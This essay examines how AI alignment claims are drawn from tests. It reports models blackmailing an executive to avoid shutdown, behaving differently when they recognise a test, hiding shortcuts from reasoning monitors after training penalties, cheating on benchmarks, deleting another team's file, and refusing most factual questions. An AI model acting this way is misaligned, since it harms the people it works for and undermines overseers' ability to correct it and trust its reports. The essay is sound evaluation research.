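Engineers largely agree on whether a program works, so OpenAI could show that SWE-bench Verified was faulty. Evaluators have less common ground when they make an alignment claim. Such a claim is a public statement, based on tests, that a model does or does not act as its developers or users intend. To make one, evaluators have to invent a situation, decide which behaviour in it counts as bad, and argue that the result applies to situations they did not invent.

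### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in simulated jobs at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model manages a company's email and is instructed to advance American industrial competitiveness. It reads that an executive is having an affair and that he will shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a model that has a different goal. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair.

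In the blackmail test reported in "Agentic Misalignment", Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Each model had 100 runs, so the margin of error is eight points at most. Anthropic had described a similar test a month earlier in the Claude Opus 4 system card, its first with a detailed alignment assessment.

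Lynch and colleagues did not tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they created most of the conditions that made blackmail likely. They gave each model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, a deadline, a secret it could use as leverage, and few legitimate ways to object. They acknowledge that they deliberately limited the models' options, and that putting so many important facts close together may have made blackmail unusually conspicuous.

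The researchers also tested which parts of the setup mattered, using a related scenario in which the model could leak documents to a competitor. When they removed both the conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, only one model leaked anything, and it did so in 1 per cent of runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the blackmail scenario, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. In an adapted version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. The two models may have behaved better than the others, or the adapted version may have provoked them less.

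The subtitle of *Agentic Misalignment* is "How LLMs could be insider threats". To get from the test to that claim, a reader has to assume something about real offices:

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{blackmail} \mid s)$$

Here s stands for each situation an agent might meet at work. The test estimates the last term for one situation but does not measure how common that situation is. If one email agent in a million ever met such circumstances, a blackmail rate of 96 per cent would produce about one attempt per million agents, provided that other situations led to no blackmail. Lynch and colleagues said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly treats reports of models exploiting their tests as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

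The results do support the narrower claim that, in mid-2025, several companies' safety training did not reliably stop their models from blackmailing someone when blackmail was the obvious way to keep pursuing a goal. This matters even if the situation almost never arises, because the companies presumably hoped their training would work in unfamiliar situations too.

### Lessons from ape language

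A month later, Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some American Sign Language, once signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences. He changed his mind when he went back over the videotapes and studied the people's behaviour as well as the chimpanzee's. He found that Nim was often imitating what his teachers had just signed.

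Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has repeated several of these mistakes. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, too rarely include control conditions, have weak theories of what scheming is, and describe models' outputs in terms of beliefs and desires without showing that the models have them.

*Agentic Misalignment* holds up fairly well against the first complaint because it reports rates over many runs. It also controls for the conflict and the threat. Controls for the staging would help more. Researchers could keep the scenario otherwise identical but make the affair one detail among thousands of dull emails, or let the model appeal to someone who could postpone the shutdown. If blackmail disappeared in the first version, the original rate would be largely due to how prominently the researchers had displayed the affair.

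According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models committed less sabotage when the researchers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" from the scenario. The commenter asked how much of the result depended on these phrases and how much on misalignment. A model that misbehaves mainly when told that it is powerful and in a sandbox may still be dangerous, but a developer would expect misbehavior in different situations than from a model that misbehaves without those cues.

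The complaint about mental language is harder to settle. "The model blackmailed the executive to avoid replacement" combines a description of an email with a theory about why the model wrote it. The model may have been pursuing its assigned goal or continuing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened computer turns on its owner. The harm to the executive would be the same either way, but the two theories lead to different predictions, because a model that imitates fiction should behave better when its surroundings look less like fiction.

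News coverage tends to describe AI behaviour in mental terms. When UK evaluators found in 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions online, Scientific American ran Stokel-Walker's article under the title *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, with a second headline about the agents going "rogue". The evaluators could observe unauthorised actions, but calling them "deception" requires evidence about what the agent was trying to make somebody believe, and "rogue" implies a lasting disposition.

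The claim that a model is merely confused is also a theory about its mind, and it needs evidence too. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?*, a post about diagnosing models' bad behaviour, warns against concluding too quickly that a model is either misaligned or "just confused". The commenter recommends changing one part of the situation at a time, which is close to what Summerfield and colleagues want.

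Researchers who stage misconduct have a good reply to the charge that their scenarios are contrived, which is that rare and severe behaviour has to be provoked before anyone can study it. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one out of 100,000 ordinary conversations. An evaluator who reads 10,000 of them has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it even once. If she sees nothing, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is

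$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where n is the number of conversations. To conclude that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million conversations without an incident. Car makers crash cars into walls for a similar reason. The crash shows what happens to the passengers, and other records show how often people crash.

This reply justifies using artificial situations but not leaving out controls, which take little work to add once a scenario exists. It also leaves the frequency unknown, and AI companies have no data as complete as a country's road accident statistics that would show it.

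### When a model recognises the test

Staged tests have another weakness, which is that a model, unlike a car in a crash test, may be able to tell that it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

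Lynch and colleagues looked for this effect by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. If q is the share of runs that the model takes for tests, the evaluator will observe

$$r = 6.5q + 55.1(1 - q)$$

If a model recognises the test in 10 per cent of runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is about 50 per cent. If it recognises the test in 90 per cent of runs, the rate is about 11 per cent. A developer could therefore report a large improvement between two models that differ only in how often they recognise the test.

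The researchers sorted the runs by what the model said, so the two rates are not quite a controlled comparison. Whatever made the model call a situation real in one run may also have made it more willing to blackmail. Both rates are also well below the 96 per cent in the main test, so asking the model to think about testing may itself have changed its behaviour.

A model may behave well because it recognises the test, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Alarming results are also harder to trust, because a model may misbehave when it recognises the test but misunderstands what the evaluator wants. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gives the example of a model that concludes it is taking a test of its deception abilities "that I should pass". Evaluators cannot correct a score by simply moving it up or down unless they know which effect is larger for the given model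 and scenario.

One response is to make tests more realistic. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests based on honeypots, which are systems that computer-security experts set up to attract attackers. The researchers gave models ordinary coding tasks in real internal codebases and did not plant any weaknesses. The tasks offered a chance to tamper with safeguards, which an aligned model would have no reason to do. A violation in such a test would be hard to blame on a melodramatic scenario. But if the test finds no violations, that result covers only the kind of work tested, and the 3/n limit still applies.

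Developers have begun to discuss the problem in their own reports. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models were weak at deception on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals, and it considers whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each claim. The argument relies partly on the models' limited ability to reason subtly about evaluation. That part of the argument gets weaker as models improve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then found the answers online.

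The assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A separate section covers the key assumptions behind the report's assessment of loss of control. Publishing these assumptions lets outsiders see which ones to challenge, though it does not make them true.

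### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and in August both published the results under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards for the tests. The models are long out of date, but two competing evaluators still rarely examine many of the same models at the same time and publish what they found.

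| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Other company's models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, attempts to get round safety training, false statements, scheming | Sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, undermining of oversight |
| Better results for the other company | Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted | o3 was as well aligned as Claude or better |
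| Worse results for the other company | Claude models resisted attacks less well than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse |

OpenAI tested whether Claude follows an "instruction hierarchy", in which a model gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's. OpenAI had previously published a method for training models to do this. Anthropic concentrated on what a model does on its own initiative in long simulated conversations, which it had already researched extensively. Both companies mostly used tests they already had, and building new ones for a pilot would have taken months. The choice of subjects is therefore better evidence of what each company had invested in before 2025 than of its philosophy of safety or what it thought most important about its rival.

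The companies also tested different kinds of refusal. In Anthropic's simulations of misuse, a model did well by refusing to help. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions, a refusal avoided a false statement but left the question unanswered. The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of these questions. OpenAI acknowledged that this showed some awareness of uncertainty but said it limited the models' usefulness. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made more false statements.

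Which behaviour is better depends on the metric. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with these invented results.

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 20 | 10 | 70 | 67% |
| Bold model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 56% |

The bold model wins on right answers, while the cautious one wins on the number of errors and on accuracy when it does answer. An evaluator who wants a single score could subtract a penalty, k, for each wrong answer:

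$$\text{score} = \text{right} - k \times \text{wrong}$$

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, the cautious model scores 20 − 10k and the bold one 50 − 40k. They tie when k is 1, and the cautious model wins when a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. A lawyer checking citations would probably choose a high k, but someone looking for pub quiz ideas might not. OpenAI reported refusals separately instead of combining them into a single score, so readers could apply their own k.

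Anthropic found GPT-4.1 too willing to help with misuse, while OpenAI found Claude too easy to manipulate. Both reports could be correct despite the apparent conflict, because GPT-4.1 was not one of the models that beat Claude on resistance to attack, and a model can refuse plain requests while giving in to disguised ones. Calling one company's models safer would require an assumption about which test matters more.

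Each company's praise for its rival is the most persuasive part of the exercise. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with o3. It also relied heavily on its own models to run and grade conversations, and model judges tend to favour their own answers. It still concluded that o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude. Findings that flatter the evaluator's own products deserve more suspicion, and OpenAI warned that differences in access and its familiarity with its own models made exact comparisons unfair. The exercise supports claims about particular models on particular tests in mid-2025, and it showed that competitors could find and publish weaknesses in each other's models.

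### A penalty in the wrong place

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

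An evaluator who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported excellent progress. Such a metric multiplies two things together:

$$\text{admitted rate} = \text{shortcut rate} \times \text{chance of admitting one}$$

Suppose a model consistently takes a shortcut on 40 per cent of tasks, but its chance of mentioning one falls from 90 to 35 per cent. The share of tasks on which it admits to a shortcut drops from 36 to 14 per cent, also a fall of 61 per cent, even though the model takes shortcuts as often as before.

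Google's figures alone do not show whether the total number of shortcuts rose or fell. The answer depends on what the 11.2 and 36.4 per cent are shares of. If they are shares of all tasks, unmentioned shortcuts rose by 25.2 percentage points. The total then rose if the model had originally taken admitted shortcuts on fewer than about 41 per cent of tasks, and fell if it had taken them on more. If they are shares of all shortcuts, 100 shortcuts before the error would correspond to about 54 afterwards, about 20 of them unmentioned. The total would have fallen by 46 per cent, but the fall in admitted shortcuts would still have exaggerated the improvement. On either reading, unmentioned shortcuts became more common, which should worry anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning.

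The simpler metric tacitly assumes that a model's reasoning is as faithful a record after training as before. People would probably assume this for convenience, because a program can easily search written reasoning for admissions, whereas finding an unmentioned shortcut requires examining the work itself. Google must have had some way of finding unmentioned shortcuts, or it could not have reported the 36.4 per cent. Any such method will also miss some shortcuts, and if the model became better at concealment during the run, the true rise was larger.

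Google's accident is weaker evidence than a planned experiment, because other things may have differed between the runs it compared. But researchers at OpenAI had already produced a similar result deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model in training for writing about its intention to cheat, and it learned to hide the intention while continuing to cheat. Together the two cases are a good argument for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. They don't show that every model's reasoning is misleading, or that unpenalised reasoning is complete.

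### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Outsiders rarely see how a company trains its models, so they depend more on tests of the finished product. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which Gray Swan describes as how often agents "cheat to complete ordinary tasks". The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models on it.

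*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, and four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent.

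Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. "Cheating" may be the wrong word if the agent never checked who was using the file, since a colleague who did the same might be careless rather than dishonest.

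Other evaluators use different definitions. One of NIST's categories is solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have and would not have in the realistic version of the task. Deleting another team's file would not count. Under a narrower definition, all the rates on Gray Swan's benchmark might fall, though not necessarily by the same amount. A model that is often careless but never tampers with a score would benefit the most.

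Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and keep them private, as MLCommons does with its prompts, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks are as ordinary as the description suggests. Gray Swan publishes the results for each model and environment, so a buyer can see where a model went wrong. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. One Nvidia model did very badly on the tracker's prompt-injection test, which is some evidence that the relationship has not biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

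The average weights all 25 scenarios equally, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheats 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. A company could keep the first model away from one type of task, but it would have to check the second model's work on every type.

Small differences between models are also uncertain. The 25 scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, about as wide as it would be with 140 independent runs. Chance could therefore explain the 3.9-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, the best of the Gemini 4 models, and some of the order among the top seven, but not the 62-point gap between first and last.

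Cheating rates from other evaluators vary just as widely. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every capability evaluation the UK institute ran. All five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and compared his results with NIST's on the Cybench benchmark.

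| Evaluator | What was tested | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, as cited by Kouremetis | All Cybench logs | 0.3% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra, all runs | 0.8% |
| AISI, as cited by The Decoder | GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks | 14.1% |
| Kouremetis | Successful runs only, 22 models | 37.1% |
| METR, as cited by MIRI | Attempts to cheat by Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode | about 80% |

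This spread comes partly from the models and tasks and partly from the choice of denominator. In Kouremetis's audit, models passed in 41.5 per cent of runs and passed without cheating in 26.1 per cent. Dishonest passes therefore made up 15.4 per cent of all runs and 37.1 per cent of passes. The first figure is closer to how often a user would meet the behaviour, and the second is a better guide to how far to distrust a successful result. NIST warns that its own figures reflect what its current transcript-reading tool detected, not how any model behaves in an absolute sense.

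Instructions and the behaviour of neighbouring agents also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis added strict warnings against cheating, the cheating rate dropped from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although a few models cheated more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and a company that plans to run hundreds of agents together can't assume that a rate from another setting will carry over.

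Developers' own reports are hard to compare with Gray Swan's. Dragan and Popa say that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training and did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. Gray Swan's rates of 8.0 to 19.5 per cent for Gemini 4 models sound much worse, but they cover different behaviour, including careless overreach, on different tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included a test with "impossible" coding tasks, where an honest model has to give up. Such tasks tempt a model to cheat more than ordinary ones do. Anthropic later corrected some of the numbers for that test, which outsiders could hardly have done. *EvalSafetyGap* treats a system card as authoritative about the tests a company says it ran, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than another. Gray Swan's benchmark has the advantage that every model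 faced the same scenarios.

The public claims go further than the scores. Faisal reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that people want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". TechRadar's summary of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, contains the question "The end of reward hacking?", and the headline refers to "complex tasks", whereas Gray Swan refers to ordinary ones. Even at a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar tasks.

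Cawley's headline also implies that cheating when little is at stake points to worse behaviour when more is, an assumption that gives the benchmark much of its importance. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an August 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, provides some evidence for this. It describes training a large model on many tasks that it could pass by cheating, and according to Faisal, the habit carried over into more serious misalignment. But that experiment changed how one model was trained. It does not show that a model scoring ten points lower than another company's on Gray Swan's scenarios will be more trustworthy with a hospital's records. To test that, researchers would need to follow many benchmarked models into consequential work and count what went wrong.

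So far, the scores support a claim only about tasks like those in the benchmark. On 25 private scenarios in late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated far less often than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, by Gray Swan's definition of cheating. A buyer with similar tasks has good reason to prefer it. The ranking changes on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, where Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. Earlier comparisons of agent-safety benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safest.
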